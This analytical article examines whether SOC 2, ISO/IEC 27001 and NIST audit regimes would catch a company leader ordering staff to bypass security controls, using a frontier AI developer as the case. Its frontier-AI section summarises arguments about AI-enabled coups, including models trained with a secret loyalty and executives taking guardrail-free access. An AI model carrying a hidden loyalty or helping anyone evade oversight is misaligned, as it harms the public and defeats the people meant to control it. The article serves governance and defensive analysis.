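# Whether security audits and certifications treat company leadership as a threat

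## What security audits check and how a company's leaders could be the threat

A security audit is an independent review of how an organisation protects its computer systems and the information on them. According to the *security audit* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the reviewer examines records and activities to judge whether the controls are adequate, check that people follow the organisation's policies and procedures, and recommend changes. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a locked server room or a rule that two people must approve a change in software. The auditors may be the organisation's own staff (a first-party audit, in NIST's *audit* entry), a customer, or an independent outside firm.

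An organisation's leaders (the chief executive, other senior executives and controlling owners, or the top officials in a public agency) approve its security policies. The same people usually decide what the auditor examines, accept the risk that remains after controls are applied, and hire the auditor. This arrangement is reasonable when the danger is a careless employee or an outside thief, but it is much less clear what happens when a leader gives an order to bypass, meaning an instruction to switch off a control, skip it, or exempt somebody from it.

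### Attestation, certification and authorization

Audits end in different kinds of document, and people in the software business use the names loosely.

An attestation is a signed opinion by an independent accountant on statements that management has made. The familiar example is SOC 2, a framework of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). As arc42's *SOC 2* page explains, it produces an examination report rather than a certificate, and companies share the report with customers and prospects. According to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), an auditor's account of the work, only security must be covered, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A "Type 2" report covers both whether the controls were soundly designed and whether they operated over a period of time. Management makes its assertion first, and the accountant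 then examines the same subject. A table comparing accountants' examinations, published by the US Department of Labor (2022), therefore has a single row for both. The reports serve a commercial purpose. According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page, they help their users assess the risks of outsourcing. A customer with that worry wants to know whether a supplier will lose its data, which is a separate question from whether the supplier's chief executive is honest.

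In certification, an accredited body issues a certificate that an organisation's management system (its standing set of policies, roles and routines) meets a published standard, usually ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Accreditation is a formal demonstration of the certifying body's competence, impartiality and consistency, according to Gaia-X's *Accreditation* entry, which reproduces the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000. The same vocabulary uses "attestation" more broadly than accountants do, so Gaia-X's *Certification* entry defines certification as one type of attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation* entry states that the resulting statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

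In the US federal government, assessors inform the decision to authorize a system to operate, but a senior official inside the hierarchy makes it. NIST's *authorizing official* entry describes a senior federal official or executive who can formally assume responsibility for running a system "at an acceptable level of risk". An older NIST definition, which calls this act accreditation, has the official "explicitly accept the risk" on the basis of an agreed set of controls. The procedure now comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

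### Controls on powerful access

The controls most likely to restrain a leader concern privileged access, which lets a person change systems, permissions or logs in ways that ordinary users cannot. The fullest public catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Five practices provide most of the protection against misuse of this access.

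- Least privilege: each person gets only the access that his or her assigned tasks require.
- Separation of duties: no single person holds every key to a sensitive job. In NIST's example, the staff who administer access do not also administer the audit function, so nobody can both grant a permission and erase the trace of it.
- Logging: the system records each use of a privileged function.
- Periodic access review: at fixed intervals somebody goes through the list of privileges and removes those that no longer have a justification.
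- Break-glass access: in an emergency a person may skip the normal approvals, on the understanding that others will review the episode afterwards. NIST lists emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

NIST's discussion of logging covers authorised users who misuse their powers, by accident or on purpose, and outsiders who have taken over an account. A chief executive with a login is an authorised user, and the wording makes no exception for executives. But NIST's *privileged user* entry describes someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform functions that others may not. The *privileged user* entry from SNIA, the storage industry's association, comes closer to covering company leaders, since it says a person may hold such powers "by virtue of function or seniority". Its examples, though, are all technical staff who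 administer systems, storage and networks.

A more serious weakness of separation of duties is that people can defeat it by colluding. NIST acknowledges this when it says the practice reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two colleagues who want to cheat must find each other, trust each other and agree, which is hard enough to make the control worth having. A leader who commands both of them can get around it much more easily. Each may carry out half of the job without knowing about the other half, or may know and comply for fear of dismissal.

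### Five ways round the controls

Financial auditors call it management override when managers use their authority to bypass controls that otherwise work. In security, it can take at least five forms. The examples below are invented, and each involves a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The simplest way for leaders to pose a threat is to use their own access. For example, a founder who set up the company's first servers might still have an administrator account years later and use it to copy the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a private machine. The log would show this as an authorised action by an authorised user. A periodic review should have removed the account long before, but a junior reviewer would have had to write that the founder did not need it.

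Leaders can also order a subordinate to act. For example, a chief executive might ask the head of infrastructure to turn off usage monitoring on one computing cluster for a weekend because it slows an important experiment. NIST's catalogue lists disabling a control as a privileged function and has a rule to prevent ordinary users from doing it, but the head of infrastructure is a privileged user, so the rule would not prevent this. The record would show the head of infrastructure's name and a technical reason, but not the chief executive's involvement.

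A third route follows formal procedure throughout. For example, the security team warns that five executives can query an internal model with no record of what they ask. The chief operating officer replies that monitoring would expose confidential strategy, and signs a statement accepting the residual risk, which is the risk left after controls. The team then files a security exception, a recorded permission not to follow a rule. An auditor who later checks whether exceptions have a senior signature will find one, and may well count this exception as evidence that the process works.

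An audit also has a scope, which is the systems, people, period and criteria it covers. If the developer commissions a SOC 2 report on the service that gives business customers access to its models, but leaves out the research cluster where it trains the next model, every statement in the report can be true even though the report doesn't cover the company's most sensitive system. A customer who reads only the auditor's opinion will not notice the omission.

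Finally, leaders can pressure the auditor. Suppose a draft report criticises an emergency account that several executives share. The finance chief then mentions to the auditor that the contract is up for renewal and that a rival firm has been in touch, and the auditor replaces the criticism with a suggestion in a private letter. If the company had chosen the auditor because it expected a lenient opinion, that would be opinion shopping.

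These five routes leave different traces. If leaders use their own access, the log shows their names, but if they order an employee to act, it shows the employee's name. An accepted risk leaves a signed document that looks like compliance, and a narrow scope may leave the auditor nothing to find. Better logging, the obvious remedy, therefore works well only against leaders' use of their own access.

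### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Any company can have a leader who ignores its security rules. This is a particular concern at frontier AI companies because, some argue, one person could do a great deal with the AI systems those rules protect.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the argument most fully. It lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI. They argue that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and strategic planning could replace many of those people, and would work for whoever controlled them.

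The authors add that the chief executive of an AI company is well placed to be that person. The chief executive could cite security or productivity to demand exclusive access to the newest models, and senior figures can direct computing power to their own projects. Once AI systems do the research, the company no longer needs the employees who might have objected or talked to a journalist. A leader could also have a model trained with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

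Forethought concludes that the most significant threat to information security comes from insiders, "especially senior executives", who may hold or demand permissions that let them access models without guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). Security measures must therefore work even against the company's most senior people. Most audit regimes would have to address this conclusion.

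This is an argument, not a finding, and it draws on the history of coups, laboratory demonstrations that a model can hide its goals, and invented scenarios. It assumes capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, when the authors published it. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, but they expect safeguards to help anyway, since some leaders may try to seize power only if they see an easy chance.

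In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He roughly estimated two uncertain steps at around 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then said the answer might be higher because a head of state and a company provide separate routes. He thought the company's route was technically harder. A president can openly press for obedient systems, but a company would have to hide what it had done, and someone might discover it years later by running a newly invented test on a stored copy of the model. He added that military hardware would run on hundreds of specialised systems rather than one company's general model.

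Filan objected that a leader who built a secretly loyal model would have reason to fear that it was secretly loyal only to itself. Davidson granted that this might make a cautious company hesitate, but doubted that it would deter one already deploying its models everywhere.

Davidson told Filan that, in practice, there are few effective checks on AI companies' chief executives. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk liked. Davidson offered no evidence for this allegation in the interview. Executives could also misuse their access in more ordinary ways than a coup, such as reading customers' private conversations with a chatbot or quietly biasing its answers. They would need to get past many of the same controls to do so, so whether an auditor would notice matters even to people who doubt the coup scenario.

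### Five questions for any audit regime

Five questions separate a regime that might catch a leader's order from one that would pass over it.

1. Does it name leaders as a possible source of harm? A standard can mention top management on every page, as the people responsible for security, and never count them among the people who might misuse a system. A general reference to "insiders" is a partial answer, because assessors can easily read it as meaning staff.

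2. Does it require controls that bind them? A control binds a chief executive only if the chief executive cannot waive it alone. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights meets this test if one of them is beyond the chief executive's power to dismiss. If both report to the same boss, it probably does not.

3. Would its tests detect an order to bypass? An auditor who takes a sample of access requests and checks each for an approval will learn little, since an engineer acting on orders has approval. A better test might begin with gaps in the logs and trace each one back to the person who wanted it, or ask engineers in private what executives had told them to do.

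4. Can leaders narrow its scope? This turns on who draws the boundary, and on whether a reader of the final report can see what lies outside it.

5. Do findings reach someone they do not control? A regulator may qualify, or a board whose members the chief executive cannot replace. Independence from one leader is no proof of good intentions, however. A reader's comment beneath the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* offered, as food for thought, a cynical version in which politicians use the fear of coups to install their own allies as supervisors of AI companies. The question therefore extends to who appoints the recipient, and who can remove them.

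## SOC 2: what the criteria and a published report say about management

A SOC 2 examination starts with decisions by the company's management. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), a guide for companies planning one, management identifies the services and systems the report will cover, picks the categories, chooses between a type 1 and a type 2 report, and sets the period. It also decides how to treat suppliers such as a cloud host. KPMG advises companies to survey their senior executives about the risks the report should address. Its planning list does not include asking employees about risks from those executives.

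Management then writes a description of the system's infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures, and lists the controls. It asserts that the description is accurate and the controls are suitably designed, and the accountant gathers evidence on both before giving an opinion.

Management also supplies most of what the accountant judges the controls against. Many of the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the standard behind SOC 2 reports, include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 engagement, those objectives are the commitments management has made to customers, in contracts or public statements, and what the system must do to honour them and comply with the law. If an AI developer promises customers only that outsiders cannot read their conversations, the accountant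 may have little ground to object if the chief executive can. A broader promise, for instance that people see only the data their jobs require, would cover the chief executive too.

A type 1 report, unlike a type 2, gives an opinion only on the design of the controls at a single date, and describes no tests of whether they worked. The difference matters here because a control fails in operation when staff are ordered to bypass it. A company may have a well-designed rule that two engineers must approve every change, and still drop it if the founder asks.

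### Criteria and points of focus

A SOC 2 report that covers only security uses 33 "common criteria". Seventeen deal with how a company governs itself and come from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five private-sector organisations that publishes guidance on internal control and fraud. AICPA added the other sixteen, which deal with access, system operations, changes to software, and risks from disruption and suppliers.

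Each criterion is a sentence or two long. Under each one, AICPA lists several points of focus, which describe important characteristics of the criterion. Most of what could restrain a leader is in these points, and they are not mandatory. AICPA states that using the criteria does not require assessing whether a company addresses each point, and management may adapt a point or consider other characteristics instead. The accountant still has to conclude that the controls satisfy the criterion, but can do so for a company that has, for example, no whistle-blower hotline.

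The wording quoted below comes from the March 2020 version of the criteria. AICPA revised the document in 2022, and Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* records that AICPA still offered the 2022 version on 1 November 2026. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022), the revision changed only the points of focus, not the criteria themselves. Under risk assessment, these points now include residual risk and management's decisions to accept, reduce or share risks. Management's acceptance of risk is therefore a more visible part of the process, but EY mentions no requirement that anyone else agree to it. The revised points on access cover every type of account, including the service accounts that programs use.

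The most relevant 2022 revision concerns software changes. Wolf & Company, an audit firm, interprets the new points in its summary, *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. That would hinder an executive who changes a system personally, but it would do much less to stop one who tells an engineer to make the change and a second engineer to approve it.

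In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft update of the Trust Services Criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). A second draft would change the criteria for management's description of its system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

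### Boards, authority and fraud

CC1.2 is the criterion that most obviously applies to leaders. It calls for a board of directors that "demonstrates independence from management" and oversees internal control. Its points of focus include having enough independent members, with the expertise to ask senior management probing questions and act on the answers. If a company meets this criterion in substance, its chief executive answers to an independent board.

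The glossary, however, weakens the requirement that the board be independent of management. AICPA defines a board as whoever oversees the entity's strategic direction, and says that in a small business this may be the owner. A founder who owns the whole company could therefore argue that they are both the management and the board, though an accountant might well refuse to accept this.

CC1.3 covers reporting lines and authority. Under one of its points of focus, management and the board define and limit people's authority and separate duties "as necessary at the various levels of the organization", so executives help set the limits on their own power. Under CC1.1, the board and managers at all levels should show through their directives and behaviour that integrity matters. An order to bypass controls would clearly breach this, but the accountant would first have to learn of it.

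Employees are the people most likely to report misconduct by management. A point of focus under CC2.2, on internal communication, describes separate channels "such as whistle-blower hotlines" as a fail-safe for when normal channels do not work, and says they should allow anonymous or confidential reports. It doesn't say who should receive the reports, so a hotline that forwards them to the chief executive's office would fit its wording, though perhaps not its purpose.

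Leaders appear as possible wrongdoers mainly under CC3.3, which covers fraud. Under one point of focus, the assessment of fraud risk considers "how management and other personnel might engage in or ...". Another covers opportunities for the unauthorised use of assets, which could include model weights or computing power. Under a related point in CC3.4, the company considers new leaders' attitudes to internal control when management changes.

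None of the common criteria uses the term "management override", and neither do their points of focus in the 2020 version. AuditFront's *SOC 2 CC3.3*, an unofficial guide, adds fraud "arising from management override of controls" to its paraphrase of the criterion, but those words are in neither version of the criterion itself. A point of focus revised in 2022 might use the term, but neither EY's summary nor the list of notable updates in BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* mentions such a change.

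### Access and monitoring

The access criteria apply to everyone, and nothing in them or their points of focus exempts executives. CC6.1 requires software and rules to protect information, CC6.2 requires authorisation before anyone receives credentials, and CC6.3 requires the company to consider least privilege and separation of duties when it grants or changes access. The points of focus add approval by the asset's owner and periodic review.

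The AICPA defines authorization loosely, as the granting of access "by a person that has the authority to grant such access". A chief executive who tells an administrator to open an account has probably met that definition, unless the company's own rules give that decision to someone else. The AICPA also defines policies loosely, as statements by management or board members about what people should do to effect control, which may be "implied through actions and decisions". A long-standing custom that executives skip the access review would be easier to pass off as policy than an order to switch off the logs, which would be hard to describe as effecting control.

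CC7.2 requires the company to monitor its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, and one of its points of focus includes "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". This monitoring is useful against a founder who quietly copies model weights with an old administrator account, but less useful against an engineer who disables monitoring on instruction, since the engineer can say the action was authorised.

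The two CC4 criteria deal with checking the controls. Under CC4.1, the company evaluates whether its controls exist and function, and management varies the scope and frequency of separate evaluations according to risk. Under CC4.2, the company reports deficiencies to the people responsible for correcting them, "including senior management and the board of directors, as appropriate". If the chief executive ordered the deficiency, the report may go to the chief executive first.

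### METR's type 1 report

Companies usually share SOC 2 reports privately, but METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems, has put one on its website. METR has about 30 staff and does not develop frontier models, but it holds sensitive information from its partners, including the performance, identity or existence of unreleased models.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers only the security of the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed its opinion on 16 December 2025. The opinion concerns the design of the controls on a single day, 1 August 2025.

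METR lists three controls under CC1.2. Senior management briefs the board at least once a year on cybersecurity and privacy risk. Board members have enough expertise to oversee management, and bring in outside experts as needed. The board includes directors who are independent of the company. As written, these controls provide real oversight, but the annual briefing comes from the managers the board oversees, and the controls don't specify a number or proportion of independent directors.

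METR's main control on privileged access is a single sentence that restricts administrative access to "only authorized personnel" and lists the components covered, including databases, encryption keys and the moving of changes into the live system. The report doesn't state how many people have such access or whether the chief executive is one of them. Misuse would be harder because METR reviews access every quarter and only someone other than the author of a change can approve it, after which the version-control system keeps a permanent record. METR also prevents end-users from disabling its anti-malware software, but that control doesn't mention administrators.

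The other controls are equally brief. METR lists seven under CC2.2, and none is a whistle-blower line. It may still have one, since a report need not list every practice, and the criteria allow the omission. METR's annual risk assessment includes "the potential for fraud", without specifying whose. The sentence describing this assessment is listed as a control under six criteria. Under CC4, METR relies on annual self-assessments, vulnerability scans, supplier reviews and incident logging. METR writes elsewhere in the description that "upper management evaluates the facts and circumstances related to any suspected control breakdown". That is a sensible way to handle an engineer's mistake, but less so if upper management caused the breakdown.

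According to METR's own description, controls can be no more effective than the integrity and ethical values of the people who create, administer and monitor them. Insight Assurance cautions that any system of internal control has inherent limitations, including "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". An order to bypass controls is a kind of circumvention, so the opinion offers no assurance against it, though it doesn't mention who might give the order.

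Insight Assurance concludes only that METR's controls were suitably designed to meet its commitments if they operated effectively and if Amazon's cloud business, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own. The accountants did not test whether the quarterly reviews took place every quarter, whether anyone kept access after a reviewer objected, or whether management briefed the board. Type 1 reports normally omit such tests, so an organisation could receive the same opinion even if its chief executive routinely ignored the rules.

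### SOC 2 against the five questions

SOC 2 barely mentions leaders as a possible source of harm. The clearest mention is in a point of focus on fraud that companies are not required to address. METR's report, for example, includes a fraud control that doesn't mention management.

SOC 2 also doesn't require any control that the chief executive cannot waive alone. An independent board comes closest, but CC1.2 has it oversee the system of controls and doesn't give it a say when an executive wants an exemption. A company could choose to require a director's approval before anyone copies model weights. If it listed that rule among its controls, a type 2 examination would test it, so SOC 2 can check strong restraints on leaders that a company adopts voluntarily.

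The SOC 2 criteria set out what a company must achieve but let the accountant choose the tests, so the criteria alone don't show whether an audit would detect an order to bypass a control. *SOC2 Framework Details*, documentation from the compliance vendor Openlane, offers some evidence, though it is a weak source. In its example of a typical failure, the auditor asks for ten access forms and finds that the chief information officer signed only nine. The deficiency is the missing signature, so the sample would have passed if the officer had signed the tenth form because the chief executive insisted. Openlane also reports that the CC1 criteria, which include the independence of the board, rarely cause companies trouble.

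A diligent accountant could do better by taking fraud risk seriously, which would mean asking how an executive might get round the controls and then interviewing the engineers. *The SOC 2 Risk Assessment Criteria*, by the audit firm Linford & Company, treats fraud as a major consideration and calls for an analysis of the schemes that might affect the company. But the AICPA appears to worry about over-standardised testing. According to CertPro, a vendor, the AICPA's guidance for peer reviewers (accountants who check other firms' work) warns against it and has them look at whether professional judgement remains central. A separate problem is that some SOC 2 reports were allegedly fabricated, and no wording in the criteria would help if nobody did the work.

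Leaders can narrow the scope, though a careful reader can usually see that they have. METR's description lists developer sandboxes and non-production accounts as outside the examination, and the opinion states that it doesn't cover Amazon's services. If an AI developer excluded its research cluster in the same way, customers who read the description would see the exclusion.

Insight Assurance addressed its opinion to METR and permits its use by METR's management, customers, business partners and suitably informed regulators, among others, but this permission doesn't oblige METR to send them the report. One point of focus under CC2.3 is that companies pass the relevant results of outside assessments to their boards, which helps if the board is independent. Beyond the board, the criteria leave distribution largely to the company, so management can withhold an unfavourable report unless a contract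 or a regulator requires it.

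## ISO/IEC 27001: top management as owner of the risk

A SOC 2 report covers a particular service and its controls, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system an organisation uses to decide what information it must protect and how. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), leaves most choices of control to the organisation. According to its introduction, people can use it to assess whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements". Much therefore depends on top management, which mostly sets those requirements.

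### How a company gets its certificate

The organisation first sets the scope of its management system. It identifies the risks to information within that scope, judges how serious each one is, and decides what to do about it. It then lists the controls it needs and compares them with Annex A, the standard's catalogue of 93 controls (ANSI, *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*). It records the results in a Statement of Applicability, which gives the necessary controls, the reasons for them, whether each is in place, and why the organisation left out any Annex A controls. The organisation may leave out controls if it can justify doing so, but it must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, the body of the standard.

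An accredited certification body then audits the system in two stages. In the first, auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they check whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance visits at least once a year. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024) quotes Steve Watkins, who co-edited the rules for certifiers, as saying that these audits consider, among other things, the boundary, the risk assessment, and how the risk decisions relate to the treatment plan and the Statement of Applicability.

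Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers (ISO/IEC, *Conformity assessment*, 2015), a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Every audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity, according to the same rulebook.

### Where the 2022 text puts authority

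Under clause 4.3, the organisation determines and documents the scope of its own information security management system. It must consider its circumstances, the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and its dependence on outside suppliers. The scope can be a whole company or one section of it, according to the definitions in the preview of ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds rules for information security certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2024). If an AI developer certified only the unit that sells access to its models, "top management" might reasonably mean the head of that unit, and the auditor might never meet the chief executive.

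Clause 5.1 makes top management responsible for providing resources, fitting security objectives to the company's strategy, and ensuring that the information security management system achieves its intended results. Under clause 5.3, top management decides who will ensure conformity with the standard and who will report to top management on the system's performance.

The most important provision for this topic is clause 6.1.3, which requires the organisation to obtain approval of its risk treatment plan, and acceptance of the residual risk, from the "risk owners". Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify these owners but doesn't specify their rank or require them to be independent of the risk.

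Under clause 9.2, internal auditors must be objective and impartial, and the organisation must make sure their results reach "relevant management". Top management then reviews the system under clause 9.3, including audit results and nonconformities, and decides what to change. The standard never mentions a board of directors, whereas SOC 2 has a criterion on the board's independence from management. The omission predates the 2022 edition, since ANSI found only small changes of wording in clauses 5.1 and 5.3 between the 2013 and 2022 editions.

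### The controls that touch leaders

Annex A states each control in a sentence or two. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to apply the controls, but companies seeking certification do not have to follow its advice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) is India's word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC 27002.

Control 5.3 requires the organisation to segregate conflicting duties. The guidance lists "bypassing of information security controls" among the risks that segregation should reduce, and advises considering collusion when designing the segregation. Where segregation is difficult, as in a small company, it suggests substitutes such as audit trails and supervision by management, although supervision by management is no use if a manager is the one bypassing the controls.

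Under Control 5.4, on management responsibilities, managers must require all personnel to follow the security policy. An order to bypass the policy would contradict this requirement unless the policy itself allowed it. The guidance recommends that the policy include a procedure for exemptions and exceptions, and that top management approve any change to the policy. It also recommends a confidential whistleblowing channel "where practicable" but, like SOC 2, doesn't specify who should receive the reports.

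The advice on privileged access (control 8.2) is more demanding. A company should grant these rights only to people competent to use them and only as far as their roles require, and it should review the rights regularly and after any reorganisation. In the guidance, "break glass" means temporary access to carry out approved changes, which is stricter than emergency access that skips approval.

The guidance on logging (control 8.15) suggests recording whenever someone turns a security system off. It also says that even privileged users should be unable to delete or disable the logs of their own activities. One protection it suggests is a public transparency file, a log open to outsiders. A chief executive would find it hard to alter this file unnoticed, but if an engineer carried out the executive's order, the file would still name only the engineer.

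Control 5.35 calls for independent reviews of security. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, management plans and initiates the reviews, the reviewer should be outside the line of authority, and the results go to the managers who asked for the review. This works well for a review of the network team, but a review of the chief executive's conduct would need someone from outside the company, because every employee is in the chief executive's line of authority. Even then, the chief executive could still receive the report.

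### A risk about the chief executive

Suppose a security engineer at an AI developer proposes adding an entry to the risk register, the company's list of identified risks: "the chief executive orders staff to switch off monitoring of internal model use".

If the management system covers only the service sold to customers, it excludes internal use of research models. Whoever keeps the risk register can then immediately reject the entry as out of scope. An auditor will examine the scope, but a documented scope that meets clause 4.3 is not a nonconformity.

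If the research systems are in scope, the engineer still has to word the risk to fit clause 6.1.2, which covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An executive who uses an unmonitored model to plan something harmful may cause none of these, since the weights stay secret and intact and everyone can still use the model. The engineer would do better to write that somebody could copy the weights unseen, which would be a loss of confidentiality. A note in ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds that information security can also involve accountability, which helps the engineer's argument a little. But ISO/IEC 27001 has no list of risks that every company must consider, so the register could conform without this risk.

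The company then scores the risk by rating its likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. It accepts any risk that scores 6 or less. The engineer proposes a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 5, for a score of 15. The chief operating officer replies that the chief executive has never done anything of the kind and lowers the likelihood to 1, so the risk scores 5 and needs no treatment. An auditor could challenge this, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires a "realistic" likelihood and "consistent, valid and comparable results". If the company rated the likelihood of a rogue administrator at 3 in the same register, it should be able to explain why it gave the chief executive a 1, though a paragraph about the chief executive's good record might be enough.

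Suppose the engineer wins and the score stays at 15. The risk needs an owner, and the head of security is a poor choice because he or she reports to the chief executive and cannot overrule an order. The company therefore names the chief executive, who is accountable for security anyway. Clause 6.1 does not prohibit a person from owning a risk that he or she poses. The auditor could object that this combines conflicting duties, contrary to control 5.3, but under the guidance the organisation determines which duties to segregate. The company could equally have named a committee of independent directors.

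The owner now has to approve a treatment. One option is to make the order harder to carry out, for example by requiring a director's consent before anybody disables monitoring. Another is "retaining the risk by informed choice", which appears in the definition of risk treatment that ISO/IEC 27006-1 repeats. The chief executive retains the risk and signs. The company writes its own acceptance criteria, and if they allow an owner to accept a risk of this size, clause 6.1.3 is satisfied. Without the signature, the auditor would have raised a nonconformity.

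A year later the chief executive gives the order to switch monitoring off. The Statement of Applicability still lists monitoring as implemented, because the company needs it against outside attackers, so switching it off creates a nonconformity that is hard to justify. Leaders can avoid even this by doing the paperwork first. They can record a planned change, reassess the risk, have the risk owner accept it again and amend the Statement, or use the exception procedure in the security policy.

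If the chief executive orders engineers to switch off a control for a weekend and they skip the paperwork, an auditor who samples records once a year may miss the gap. If the auditor finds it, clause 10.2 requires the company to determine the cause and correct it. An engineer could truthfully give the cause as "change made without approval" and leave out the chief executive. An auditor who learned about the order would have good grounds to call the nonconformity major, because the order casts doubt on every other control that the chief executive could switch off in the same way.

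### Why leaders own the risk, and what it costs

There are good reasons for this design. Somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate, and leaders are usually the only people who can pay to reduce it. A head of security who owned the risk alone might have neither the budget to fix a problem nor the power to delay a product launch. Under clause 5.1, leaders can't excuse themselves by saying that security was the IT department's job, and a signed acceptance shows a board or a court who made the decision. The standard also has to suit organisations of any size. ISO/IEC 27006-1 counts even a sole trader as an organisation, and a sole trader has no superior to accept the risk instead.

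Much of the leadership clause isn't specific to security. ISO/IEC 27001 shares its structure and some identical text with other management system standards, and certifiers apply the same general rules to quality and environmental management. A common danger in all of these fields is a leader who approves a policy and then neglects it, and the clause seems well suited to addressing that.

Risk ownership under ISO/IEC 27001 is poorly suited to a leader who means to misuse the system. That leader can influence the recorded likelihood of the misuse, decide whether to spend money on preventing it, and accept the remaining risk. The main safeguard is the risk owner's signature, but it restrains a chief executive only if somebody with power over the chief executive reads it, which the standard doesn't require. A company can solve the problem by making independent directors the owners of any risk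 that executives pose, though a chief executive who intended to switch off the monitoring would have little reason to propose this. If the company did adopt such a rule, auditors could check that it was followed, because clause 9.2 covers the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's.

### Rules for the certifier

ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes certifiers' reliance on revenue from the clients they audit as "a potential threat to impartiality". It also lists intimidation, such as the threat of being replaced. These passages are principles, not auditable requirements, but a binding clause forbids certifiers to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise their impartiality. A certifier must also identify its conflicts of interest, consult a balanced range of interested parties, and document any residual risk. The certifier's top management then decides whether that risk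 is acceptable, which gives them much the same role as the client's top management.

Other rules keep certifiers from judging their own work. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), a summary by the accreditation body IAS, a certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems. If it has carried out internal audits for a client, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. It must also evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. ISO/IEC 27006-1, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 49.4 ISO/IEC 27006-1 5.2.2 Conflict of interest*, adds that the certifier may not provide the client's internal security reviews and must be independent of whoever performs the client's internal audit.

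Even under these rules, the client chooses its certifier and can choose a different one next time. Certifiers must also keep their clients' confidential information secret, so the public can learn that a certifier has suspended or withdrawn a certificate, but may not learn that a chief executive had monitoring switched off. An engineer ordered to switch it off could bypass management and complain to the certifier. Under the principles in ISO/IEC 17021-1, people who rely on a certification can expect the certifier to investigate their complaints.

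### ISO/IEC 42001

The same rulebook applies to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* lists beside ISO/IEC 27001. The two standards have the same basic structure and nearly the same leadership requirements. Under both, top management sets the policy, provides the resources and reviews the system. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a wider range of harms, because the organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The engineer would no longer need to present an executive's misuse of a model as a threat to confidentiality, but management would still decide whether to accept the risk.

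## NIST SP 800-53: the official who accepts the risk

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a chief executive can be the registered owner of a risk that he or she poses. The US federal government is stricter, requiring a named senior official to accept the risk of running each system before it starts and to answer for that decision afterwards. The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by NIST. Federal agencies must use it for their information systems, including those that contractors run for them, although national security systems have their own rules. Companies may also use it voluntarily, so an AI developer could come under it by choice or because it runs a system for an agency.

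### From catalogue to authorization

The catalogue groups controls into families with letter codes, such as AC for access control, AU for audit logs and CA for assessment and authorization. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control. AC-3, for example, requires a system to enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2) adds a second person's approval. Many controls contain blanks where the organisation specifies details, such as which commands need approval or how often a review takes place.

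NIST does not expect any organisation to adopt the whole catalogue. In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, it assigns some of the controls to three baselines, which are starting sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The organisation rates separately how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest rating determines the baseline. If the theft of model weights would do grave harm, the cluster that stores them is a high-impact system, even if a day's outage would do little harm.

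NIST's latest revision of the catalogue, issued in August 2025, mainly concerned software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). It did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that the agency still updates.

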